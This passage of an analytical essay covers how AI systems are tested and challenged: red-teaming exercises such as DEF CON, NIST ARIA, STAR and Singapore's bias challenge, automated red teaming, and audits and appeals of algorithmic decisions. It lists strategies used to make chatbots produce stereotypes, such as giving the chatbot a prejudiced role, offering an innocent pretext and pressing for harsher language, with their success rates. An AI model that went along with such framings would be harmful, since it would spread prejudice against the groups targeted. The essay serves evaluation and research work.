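In 164 pairs the trait made no difference to the flag. In the other 36, the model flagged the self-employed version 32 times and the employee version four times. If the trait were equally likely to push a claim either way, a split this uneven would occur about twice in a million tests. So self-employment makes the model more likely to flag a claim. That may be justified if self-employed people make more mistakes, which the office could check by investigating random samples of both groups, provided its investigators read the rules correctly. Matched claims can also understate a problem. If testers change a claimant's nationality but not the address or work history, they may miss bias that works through those details.

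Testers can also change details that should not matter, such as moving a payday by one day, and see whether the score jumps. A large jump suggests that the model relies on something its builders did not intend. Testers could raise every rent by 10% to get a rough idea of how the model might behave next year.

Subgroup tests use real records. The office wrongly flags 850 of the 9,700 claims without serious errors, or about 9%. But suppose 1,900 of those claims come from self-employed people and the model flags 380 of them. The wrongful flag rate is then 20% for the self-employed and 6% for everyone else. The true gap may be even larger, because investigators may have misread the rules on irregular earnings and recorded errors in some self-employed people's claims that were actually correct.

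All these tests presuppose a model. Majumdar and colleagues favour questioning the project earlier. They suggest asking whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do, and imagining that the system works technically but fails socially. At the benefits office, a team could draft a rival plan to rewrite the rent question and estimate how many of the 300 errors each plan would prevent. This kind of questioning requires no access to a model, but a sponsor can ignore an argument more easily than a failed test.

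### Three public exercises

In 2020, Twitter users noticed that when a photograph contained a white face and a Black one, the site's automatic cropping often seemed to keep the white face. The cropping model predicted where a viewer would look first and centred the preview there. Twitter's researchers tested it on pairs of faces and reported in May 2021 that, compared with equal treatment, it favoured women over men by 8% and white people over Black people by 4%. The company began showing standard-sized photographs in full in its phone apps. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, concluded that people should decide how to crop a picture.

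That summer Twitter published the model's code and offered prizes of up to $3,500 for evidence of harms it had missed. The winner, graduate student Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces and found that the model tended to favour slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned ones. Other entrants found that it tended to cut older and disabled people out of group photographs and to favour Latin script over Arabic. Twitter's earlier comparison covered only race and gender, so it could not have revealed most of this. But Twitter had already decided to abandon most automatic cropping because of users' complaints and its own study, so these discoveries required little further change. In November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, it dismissed most of Chowdhury's team.

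Chowdhury's nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, was involved in the next two exercises. At DEF CON in August 2023, people tested language models built by eight organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*). Contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, and winners received a graphics card (*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*). The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, record 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages.

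Contestants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives success rates of 76% for faulty maths, 61% for geographic misinformation and 45% for legal misinformation. Getting a chatbot to break its own rules was harder. These rates are the shares of submitted attempts that judges accepted. Contestants chose what to submit and made only about one submission for every six conversations, so the 76% could be far from the share of sums that a chatbot gets wrong.

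The organisers had also chosen the 21 tasks, so the results provide little evidence about failures outside them. Staff of Cohere and Google, which both had models in the contest, helped write the final report, and corporate partners saw it before publication. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reports that the writers described their analysis as independent.

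The 2024 contest defined a flaw differently. Participants tested an open model called OLMo and could win cash by showing that its documentation needed to say more about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. This approach seems better suited to exposing assumptions, because testers challenge the developer's claims about the model as well as individual outputs. However, the panel that judged the reports came from OLMo's own safety programme (*To Err is AI*, 2024).

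The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used a broader approach in its 2024 pilot of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three kinds of test: prepared prompts that check what an application can do, red teaming, and field testing by people using it normally. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any adult living in the US could apply to join the red team, and that 457 people enrolled.

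The red teamers tried to make a TV guide reveal plot spoilers, a meal planner ignore dietary needs and a travel planner invent facts. NIST chose these as harmless stand-ins for leaks of private information, failures of personalisation such as harmful bias, and confidently stated falsehoods. NIST also counted it as a failure when an application withheld information it should have given, so an application could not pass by refusing everything. The exercise did not test the assumption that an application that withholds spoilers would also protect medical records.

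In its report on the pilot, NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications, from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk:

| Application | Prepared prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Red teaming produced the highest (worst) score for only one of the three systems. The meal planner did worst on eight prepared prompts, which needed no ingenuity from an attacker. The TV guide did worst with ordinary users, who reported no spoilers but rated its helpfulness and completeness as middling. Professional annotators scored its red-team and field-test conversations about equally, at 3.75 and 3.58, so the gap came from the testers' own ratings. These comparisons are rough because the scores combine different questions, but they suggest that red teaming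 is a poor substitute for watching people use a system.

Annotators found it hard to judge whether an application had broken its rules, even for spoilers and recipes. At first, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. A smaller, calibrated set of 267 judgements contained 49 violations.

The highest scorers could join an in-person exercise that October, testing office software from four developers. They also had to assess whether NIST's own list of AI risks was useful for red teaming, which few sponsors invite testers to do. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the testers found 139 new ways to make the systems fail, but the results never came out, reportedly for political reasons. A participant confirms in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025) that the team wrote a report that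 nobody published. The wider programme continued, and in September 2026 NIST issued a manual for planning similar evaluations.

### Comparing attacks with complaints

To know how much a red team has missed, one would need a list of all the system's failures, which nobody has. Complaints from real users offer a partial check. Weidinger and colleagues collected 8,360 conversations from 225 red teamers, using instructions that varied the rule to break, the type of use, the strength of the attack and, for some rules, the demographic group to target. They compared these with an earlier Anthropic exercise, the DEF CON contest and real conversations that users of a chatbot had flagged as unsatisfactory. They drew up to 4,000 conversations from each set, used software to sort them into 20 clusters by meaning, and labelled the clusters by hand. Six of the clusters show the contrast, as shares of each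 set:

| Theme | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Chatbot unable to respond | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Passwords and account security | 2.6% | 0.2% | 12% | 0.3% |
| Gender and race bias | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25% |

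The top three themes account for 49% of the conversations users flagged, but less than 1% of the red-team conversations. None of the three red-team sets fully overlapped with the flagged ones, and the red-team sets also differed greatly from one another. STAR's testers concentrated on bias because their instructions told them to. The other two exercises gave testers more freedom, but their attacks still clustered, so open instructions did not guarantee wider coverage.

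Some of the mismatch between the attacks and users' complaints has innocent explanations. STAR's testers could not upload files, which users of a real system might do. Users also flag unhelpful answers, which a safety team may reasonably consider less serious than help with a crime. Complaints also miss some harms, because someone who gets help with a crime is unlikely to report it. The clusters may partly reflect differences in writing style, and the exercises involved different models. But an organisation that judged its chatbot only by these attacks would have learned almost nothing about half of what users objected to.

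Organisations can also estimate how many faults they have missed by hiring two teams and comparing their findings. If one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 25 and 10 appear on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there are about 50 in total, of which 15 remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The method assumes that the teams worked independently and that every fault was equally easy to find. Two teams with the same brief tend to find the same faults, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out anything outside the brief's definition of a fault.

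### Criticisms and replies

Feffer and colleagues argue that claims about red teaming can verge on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. Their main complaint, based on a review of 104 research papers, is that there is no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what a report should contain. A company can therefore announce that it has red-teamed a product without revealing much about the product's safety.

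Defenders reply that red teaming finds real faults, and Feffer and colleagues agree. In all six of their cases, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The organisers of the DEF CON contest told CyberScoop that safe deployment would depend on it, and CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) calls it fundamental to understanding what AI systems can do. None of the six exercises stopped a release, but that is weaker evidence of theatre than it sounds, because a developer may reasonably fix a fault and go ahead. The criticism seems right when red teaming is used to certify safety, but much less persuasive when it is used to find faults.

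In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) also criticise AI companies for seldom explaining how they decide what counts as harm. Social media companies first relied on their own engineers to recognise harmful posts, and often underestimated harms to women and minorities. The problem may be widespread, since 69 of the papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, and only 19 dealt solely with risks that people broadly agree on, such as leaks of private data.

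Kennedy and colleagues answer that public exercises bring in people who know the norms of the places where a system will operate. This is a good reason to recruit widely, but the ARIA volunteers attacked scenarios that NIST had already chosen. Recruiting more people gives them a say in what counts as failure only if the organiser also asks them about it, as NIST did in the later exercise.

Gillespie and colleagues also worry about the testers, who may spend their days imagining what an abuser would ask for and reading the replies. Content moderators doing comparable work have developed post-traumatic stress, but there is little research on red teamers. Contractors often lack job security, and confidentiality agreements can stop employees from discussing what they find. Organisers can reduce some of these pressures. Weidinger and colleagues paid testers a local living wage and let them rest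 or opt out. Benefit claims are less disturbing to read than violent threats, but a caseworker testing an employer's model may still hesitate to report that the whole project is a mistake.

Majumdar and colleagues object that red teams usually concentrate on single models and neglect the people, software and institutions around them. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), describes its work as imitating real attacks on complete systems. This answers part of the objection, since a complete product includes much more than its model, but it leaves out the question of purpose, because the team is testing a product the company has decided to build. Majumdar and colleagues propose a framework but do not test it. They accept that methods from computer security may not transfer well to AI, and that the tools for testing whole systems still need developing.

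### Automated red teaming

Software can now do much of the attacking. One language model writes a test, the target responds, and a second model judges the response. The first model uses that judgment to choose its next test, and the cycle can run thousands of times. AI already helped to generate tests or find errors in 42 of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. By 2025 and 2026, models could also sustain long exchanges and adapt their questions, which had previously required a skilled person.

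Faculty, which has built an automated red-teaming system, argues for automation in *Beyond manual red teaming*. Human experts can explore only a few lines of questioning in the time they have. Two experts who start from the same question may soon diverge, leaving some risks untouched, and their conversations are hard to repeat on a new version of the model. Faculty has an interest in the argument, but these weaknesses are real, and STAR's uneven clusters illustrate the gaps in coverage. Automation is especially useful for retesting, since a developer can run the same large set of attacks after every change.

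The judge limits what the process can find. If it does not detect a kind of harm, the attacker gets no signal to pursue that harm, and more attempts will not help. Feffer and colleagues note that some automated exercises trained their judge on an existing collection of offensive conversations, which covered only certain kinds of offence. A judge that follows written rules is similarly limited to what somebody decided the rules would cover.

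The judge's mistakes also add up when there are many attempts. Suppose a program makes 100,000 attempts, of which 1,000 reveal real failures. If the judge catches all of those but wrongly reports 2% of the rest, it adds 1,980 false alarms. Somebody then has to sort through nearly 3,000 reports, only about a third of which are genuine. Gillespie and colleagues fear that automation will make this human work less visible and draw money away from looking after the people who do it. People also still look for new kinds of attack. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's AI centre, CAISI, describes contests to develop them.

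For the benefits office, a program could quickly generate 100,000 matched claims, vary each detail in turn and list every combination that changes the score. It would probably find that irregular earnings raise the score sharply. But a judge trained on past investigators' decisions would repeat their misreading and mark those scores as correct. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the claims with the benefit regulations.

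## Does it matter who the challengers are?

Organisations that recruit varied challengers may hope that they will attack a system in different ways, judge the same output differently or question different premises. At the benefits office, a self-employed claimant might think of testing the model with irregular earnings, feel threatened by a letter that its author considered polite, or ask why the office treats a fluctuating income as suspicious at all. Someone who is good at one of these things may be no better than anyone else at another.

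### Attacking

Weidinger and colleagues tested the first idea in STAR, their chatbot red-teaming exercise. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, they told each tester which group to target, defined by race, gender or both. Members of the targeted group made half of the attacks. The researchers thought that group members might produce more realistic attacks because they know the clichés a malicious user would use.

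Insiders got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts, compared with 29% for outsiders. If a breach of any rule counts, the figures are 41% and 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment gives no good reason to think that insiders succeed more often. The two groups may still have found different faults, because success rates measure only how often attempts worked.

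In a smaller study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what insiders do. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Koreans have a derogatory word for these universities, *jibangdae*, and many assume that people who went to one are less able. After a short lesson on AI bias, each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce harmful statements about people like them. The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous.

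| Strategy | Attempts | Judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Give the chatbot a prejudiced character to play | 37 | 70% |
| State a prejudice and invite agreement | 25 | 68% |
| Ask for a factual report on what people think | 16 | 44% |
| Set up a scene involving discrimination | 11 | 82% |
| Press for harsher language | 9 | 100% |
| Give an innocent reason for the request | 6 | 100% |

Some attempts combined several strategies, and the two perfect scores rest on very few attempts, so the details of the attacks are more informative than the scores. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in certain neighbourhoods want tutors only from prestigious universities. They asked ChatGPT to play a parent who interviews a *jibangdae* graduate and then criticises the tutor to a friend. ChatGPT added, without prompting, that the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence. Participants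 also used their own discomfort as a guide, asking follow-up questions when a reply reminded them of something that had happened to them.

This work distressed participants. Kim and colleagues gave them psychological questionnaires before and after the task and reported effect sizes, here the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. Distress rose by 1.08 and negative emotion by 1.00, both large effects. Participants also became more conscious of stigma (0.71) and thought less well of their group's standing (0.47, only just significant). Their personal self-esteem and positive emotions did not change significantly. One participant explained that when the AI speaks, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. The researchers had already turned away seven applicants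 who showed symptoms of trauma, so an unscreened group might have fared worse.

Most participants nevertheless valued the experience and were willing to repeat it. Fourteen said 45 minutes was too short. In interviews, participants described pride in their skill, a better understanding of how easily a chatbot adopts a prejudice, and a wish to protect others from it. These benefits are less certain than the negative effects, because the researchers did not measure them beforehand and had presented the task as a contribution to AI safety.

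The study had no comparison group. Graduates of Seoul's elite universities might have attacked just as well, since they have presumably heard the same prejudices, though perhaps not as their targets. It is also unclear whether participants felt distress because the insults were about them or because 45 minutes of abuse would distress anyone. The study did not follow up with participants to measure how long the effects lasted.

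### Judging

There is better evidence that people judge differently. In STAR, raters from the targeted group read most of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes, but Weidinger and colleagues also collected ratings from people outside that group. The table shows the share of conversations in which each kind of rater thought the chatbot had probably or definitely broken the rule.

| Rule | Raters from the targeted group | Other raters |
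|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |
| Both together | 45% | 39% |

The paper gives the last figure, for the other raters, as 30% in its text but 39% in its table of results. The higher number is more plausible, because outsiders flagged 41% of conversations under each rule separately. Even 39% is odd, since a pooled rate should not be lower than both of its parts. If 39% is correct, the gap is about six percentage points, not 15. The gap is statistically significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes. Only 17% of the conversations had ratings from both kinds of rater, so the comparison is mostly between different conversations.

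The raters' explanations suggest that insiders and outsiders were looking for different things. Insiders more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the user said something offensive and the chatbot failed to challenge it. They were also more inclined to excuse the chatbot if it included a disclaimer.

None of this proves that insiders are more accurate, because there is no agreed correct answer about what is offensive. Weidinger and colleagues argue that lived experience is a form of expertise and that the people a remark targets should have priority in judging it. Their argument is persuasive for hate speech, but it would be less so for judging whether a benefit claim contains an error, which depends on the regulations. Claimants could still describe what an investigation is like better than officials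 could.

STAR also matched its arbitrators, the third raters used when two ratings differed by at least two points on a four-point scale. Arbitrators had to belong to the targeted group or, if the rule concerned medicine or public affairs, have relevant professional expertise. STAR keeps all three ratings, so it preserves minority opinions that a majority vote would discard. Arbitrators usually agreed partly with each side. In one case, a chatbot had told a user that not all white women are racist. The arbitrator agreed with one rater that the chatbot should not call anyone racist because of race or gender, but decided that it had instead rejected a stereotype the user introduced.

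An arbitrator can settle a case but cannot rewrite the rule. The explanations could help someone else rewrite it, because they show which words people read differently, such as "promoting" in the disputes over stereotypes in fiction.

### Choosing what to test

STAR took its rules from Google's content policy. In a late 2024 exercise in Singapore, participants from each country helped decide what counted as bias in their own country. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, and IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* describes the results. Fifty-four experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came from nine Asia-Pacific countries, and more than 300 people from seven countries took part online.

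Before testing, the experts agreed on the three most important kinds of bias in each country. They drew on the categories of a common benchmark, but added caste for India and physical appearance for South Korea. Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom helped to run the exercise, cite the criticism that general lists of harms fit particular places badly. The additions support this criticism, since a tester using only the benchmark's categories might never have asked about caste.

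The experts then tested four language models in English and a regional language, writing as ordinary users, not attackers. In half a day they collected 1,335 successful attempts, 86.1% of which needed only one prompt. That works out to about 25 per expert, though IMDA reports about 30. Gender bias was the largest category, at 26.1%. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked especially well. This fits STAR, where insiders were quicker to object to positive stereotypes.

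Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes and English for 30.6%. This may mean the models' safeguards are weaker outside English, but the figures are shares of successes, not success rates. IMDA also accepts that the testers' language skills affected them. The exercise had no team of outsiders working from a generic list, so it cannot show how many of the 1,335 successes such a team would have found. A follow-up, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), involved more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries but tested for data leaks instead of bias.

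### Questioning premises

Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, make the case that affected people can improve the evaluation itself. J. Nathan Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, and Megan Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights. Their argument covers five parts of an evaluation, which HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025) summarises:

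- **Equipoise:** people who disagree about a system, or are unsure about it, commit to a shared test and accept its outcome.
- **Measurement:** they help to choose what the test should count.
- **Explanation:** they help to work out why the system produces its outputs.
- **Inference:** they help to correct for bias in the data behind a prediction.
- **Interpretation:** they help to decide what the findings mean.

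Hidden assumptions are easiest to see in measurement. A hospital that wants to know whether an AI system improves health might measure spending, because it has good records of it. But a patient might well point out that spending also falls when sick people stop going to the doctor.

One of their examples is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county child welfare agency in Pennsylvania introduced in 2016. When somebody phones the agency to report suspected neglect, a call worker decides whether to open an investigation. The tool searches public records on the family, including past referrals, jail and juvenile probation, and estimates the probability that each child will go into foster care within two years. It converts this probability into a score from 1 to 20, with about 5% of the children in the developers' test data at each score. The call worker sees only one score or label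 for the household, based on the highest-scoring child. Under the rules at the time of a 2023 reanalysis, a household with a score of 18 or more and a child under 16 had to be investigated unless a supervisor overruled it.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) carried out that reanalysis with HRDAG, using data and model weights from the county. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* points out that the developers had generally measured accuracy child by child and assumed the results would hold for households, which were what the agency acted on. If each child had a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, and siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of including at least one such child. Real siblings share many of the same records, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 15%. In the ACLU's own illustration, the alleged victim is a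 five-year-old who scores only 5, but the family counts as high risk because a 15-year-old sibling scores 18.

The household rule labelled 33% of Black households in the test data high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Household size did not explain the difference. Measuring the tool's results by household also sometimes showed more false alarms and larger racial gaps than the developers' method did.

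The ACLU also questioned the use of permanent marks against a family. Some variables record whether anyone in the household has *ever* been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain benefits, and nothing a parent does can change them. The "ever in jail" variable applied to 65% of Black households and 40% of others. The county said it aimed to use as much information as possible, but these variables added very little. The developers judged the model by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen child who later went into foster care above one who did not. Retraining without the permanent variables lowered that probability from 0.739 to 0.737.

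This makes it hard to defend the variables on grounds of accuracy, but removing them would not have eliminated the racial gap in recommended investigations. Among the largest households, the gap fell only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. The ACLU acknowledged that the reanalysis also left a more basic problem unresolved. Foster care placement is an agency decision, not a direct record of harm to a child, and a high score makes the agency more likely to investigate and so to find grounds for a placement.

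The case is ambiguous evidence about who should challenge a system. For the audit, an advocacy organisation and a group of data scientists analysed county records statistically. They differed from the developers in their purposes and their view of the child welfare system, but the analysis did not require anyone to have been through an investigation. An agency's own review team could have the right mixture of races and backgrounds and still measure accuracy per child.

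The relabelling of police complaints in Chicago is a better example of what members of the public can add. The police assigned each complaint one primary category, chosen by whoever took it in. *Beneath the Surface*, by the journalism nonprofit Invisible Institute, reports that a complaint listed as an illegal search might also contain an allegation of sexual violence. The institute won access to the full text of the complaints through a lawsuit. Its *Beneath the Surface Launches* reports that more than 200 volunteers met weekly for five months and labelled over 4,000 of 27,000 complaints from 2011 to 2015. The project then trained a model on their labels to sort the rest.

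The volunteers' labels showed that the police had often understated complaints, as Price recounts in HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025). Volunteers classed some complaints as sexual assault or rape that police summaries had described as something like an improper search. A model trained on the police categories would have repeated the mistake, like the benefits office's model with the misread earnings rules. Volunteers also noticed people complaining that officers had ignored reports of missing relatives. The project found more than 50 such complaints, according to HRDAG's *How Review of Police Data Verified Neglect of Missing Black Women*, and they led to a separate investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize.

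Several things changed at once in Chicago, however. The volunteers had the full text, could apply more than one label and had no reason to protect the police. Paid researchers working under the same conditions might have found many of the same allegations. That explanation fits the missing-persons complaints less well, because the project began by looking for sexual violence and widened its categories as people read. Matias and Price also draw on projects they worked on, so their examples show what public involvement can achieve but not how often it makes no difference.

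### Objections and replies

Demographic identity is a poor proxy for viewpoint. STAR's own figures support this objection. Insiders flagged 50% of the hate speech conversations and outsiders 41%, so a rater's group does little to predict how that person will rate a given conversation. Page's mathematical identity also supports the objection, because someone from a different group does not necessarily make different errors.

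The best reply is to recruit people for their experience and treat identity as a rough guide to where to find them. Kim and colleagues partly did this by asking applicants to describe how the stereotype had affected them. *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science* describes a project to revise a risk score used to prioritize homeless people for housing. The project gave decision-making roles to Black people who had been homeless and to staff who worked with homeless people. Those staff had relevant knowledge whatever their own background. The benefits office would look for people who have filled in the form while their earnings were irregular, and perhaps for the advisers who help them.

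Critics also say that a few participants cannot represent a group. The 20 Koreans were aged 19 to 38, mostly women, and had all agreed to read insults about themselves. In Singapore, no country's experts put disability or sexual orientation among their top three concerns, but a different panel might have. *Who should I involve in my research and why* offers a partial answer from health research. It argues that researchers who involve people in order to learn from them should choose those with the most relevant experience, who do not have to represent everyone else.

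Panel size matters less for discovering a problem than for measuring it. Suppose one claimant in ten misunderstands the benefits office's question about rent. A random panel of 20 claimants has an 88% chance of including at least one of them, which may be enough to reveal the problem. If only one in 100 misunderstands it, the chance falls to 18%. But the same panel could not reliably estimate how many needless investigations claimants would accept to catch one more error. Setting that number requires a proper survey, or a decision by someone accountable to the public.

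A third objection is that structured instructions may produce some of the benefits credited to diversity. STAR told testers which rule to break and which group to target, and outsiders then did about as well as insiders. Because the instructions combined race and gender at random, the tests also showed that the chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes and hate about some groups of non-white women, which separate tests by race and by gender would have missed. In the Korean study, most participants kept the researchers' prompt templates open throughout. The templates did not mention universities, so participants had to supply the content but did not have to invent the methods.

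Instructions can still include only what their writers have thought of. STAR's covered four racial groups and three genders, so testing with them would not have explored caste, which Singapore's Indian participants named before anyone wrote a prompt. Good instructions may therefore replace some of the variety among attackers, but variety seems harder to replace among the people who write the instructions and judge the results. Having other people do the attacking could also spare members of a targeted group from having to elicit insults from a system, though judges would still have to read them.

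The benefits office could test this fairly cheaply by recruiting self-employed claimants and people who have always been employees, then giving half of each group detailed instructions for building test claims and letting the rest work freely. If the self-employed claimants found more faults than the employees only when working freely, instructions could replace much of what their experience contributed. If they found more with or without instructions, the office would have a reason to keep recruiting them. It should also ask all four teams which faults the instructions omitted.

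## Can people expose a system's faults by contesting its decisions?

Claimants test a system even if nobody recruits them to a red team. They compare its decision with what they know about their own lives, and they can object when the two do not match. For example, someone with irregular earnings can notice that an agency has misread their income. But an agency that relies on appeals to find its mistakes can miss those that affect people who do not appeal.

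### Appeals as an error detector

An appeal corrects a wrong decision if the person learns of the decision, appeals against it and wins. So:

share of wrong decisions corrected = chance of learning of the decision × chance of appealing × chance of winning

An appeals process corrects a wrong decision only if the person affected learns of it, appeals and wins. Multiplying the chances of passing each step, among wronged people who reached it, gives the share of errors corrected. That share can be low even if every step looks reasonable. If 80% of wronged people learn of the decision, half of those appeal and 70% of those win, the process corrects only 28% of the errors.

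Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US government's insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers require prior authorization for many treatments, so a doctor must get their approval first. The health policy organisation KFF analysed the insurers' returns in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, or about 470,000, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. Insurers therefore fully or partly reversed about 380,000 denials, or 9% of the total.

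That 9% is a share of all denials, not of wrong ones. To find the share of errors that appeals corrected, one would also need to know how many of the 3.6 million unappealed denials were wrong, and nobody does. The answer depends heavily on what one assumes:

| Assumed error rate among unappealed denials | Wrong denials nobody appealed | Share of all wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
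| Same as on appeal (80.7%) | 2.9 million | 11.5% |
| A quarter of that (20.2%) | 0.7 million | 34% |
| A twentieth of that (4.0%) | 0.15 million | 72% |

These figures are an imperfect measure of how many denials were wrong. As KFF points out, a reversal may only mean that the original request lacked the right documents. An insurer may also uphold a denial that was wrong.

People with strong cases probably appeal more often, which would make the first row too pessimistic. But people may also give up for reasons that have little to do with the strength of their case, such as being ill or having a doctor with no time to help. The data are mixed. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, people appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment in 2022 but won 63.9% of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% of denials and won 26.3% of those appeals.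 This is the pattern one would expect if only the strongest equipment cases went to appeal. Among Medicare Advantage insurers, however, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest success rate (51.0%).

Both people and software made these denials. KFF mentions that insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures do not separate the denials that involved AI, so they cannot show whether software made more mistakes than people. The arithmetic applies to both kinds of denial.

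KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests, compared with 7.7% of all requests in 2024, and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The higher denial rate does not show that insurers became stricter, because the 2025 figures cover only the largest insurers, exclude urgent requests and give more weight to insurers with more members, regardless of how many requests they handled. Insurers also did not have to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can repeat the calculation above for 2025.

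The success rate also depends on who hears the appeal. In 2025, insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, any denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general, cited by KFF, suggests that this encourages insurers to review appeals more carefully the first time. If so, the higher rate partly reflects more careful review rather than worse initial decisions.

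Appeals also reveal only the errors that people have a reason to contest. Patients do not appeal against approvals, so they would not complain if a system approved useless treatments. Similarly, in the invented benefits office, the people behind the 150 errors it missed have no reason to come forward.

### Where contestation breaks down

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes five ways in which contestation can fail:

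| Failure | What goes wrong | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The person does not know the reason for the decision | A letter stops a payment without saying why |
| Explanation without evidence | The person gets a reason but cannot check it | The letter blames "inconsistent earnings" but omits the figures |
| Evidence without a forum | The person can show the mistake but has nowhere to take it | A claimant can prove that a flag was wrong, but only payment decisions are open to appeal |
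| Forum without standards | Reviewers can decide however they like | Two reviewers reach opposite conclusions from the same payslips |
| Standards without remedies | The person wins but nobody corrects anything | The office pays the claim but leaves the wrong earnings on file, and the model flags the claimant again |

The formula above assumes that winning leads to a correction, so it leaves out the failure in the last row. Stewart argues that researchers and lawmakers have focused on opacity and neglected the other four failures.

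To see how much access to evidence matters, Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, most of them American. A case counted as a success if it produced a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Among the 120 cases that had ended by the time of the analysis, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 in which they had some access to evidence about the system, but in only one of the 11 in which they had none. That one case concerned a fraud-detection system that had locked many Californians out of unemployment benefits, and public anger and pressure from legislators ended it.

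Eight cases failed despite access. Six of them concerned online platforms, and Stewart attributes those six losses to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

The gap between 93% and 9% is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone had access. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, so many people without evidence never reach court. Challengers who get the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop the case before it counts as a loss. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong, in which case the strength of the claim explains both the access and the win. Stewart accepts that selection almost certainly explains the pattern and makes no causal claim.

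The coding is another weakness. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if they could only make a general one, such as that it was biased. That rule comes close to sorting cases by their strength. One person coded every case, and the only check was to recode 50 of them two weeks later, which gave the same answer on access for 47. The totals also vary within the paper. Another table implies that one of the 13 cases without access succeeded, while the list of individual cases gives one of 14. None of these corrections would close the gap, but the problems are a reason not to quote the percentages as precise.

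Stewart also looked at how well organisations had explained their decisions. Challengers who had evidence won 92% to 94% of cases, whether the explanation was detailed, partial or missing. In four cases, challengers had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and they lost all four. That is too few cases to prove much, but there are also theoretical reasons to expect that explanations alone would not help much.

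### Explanations and usable evidence

Suppose the benefits office tells a claimant, "We would not have flagged your claim if your payday had been a Friday instead of a Thursday." Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation because it describes a change that would have led to a different result. It is easy to understand, but it is less clear what the claimant can do with it.

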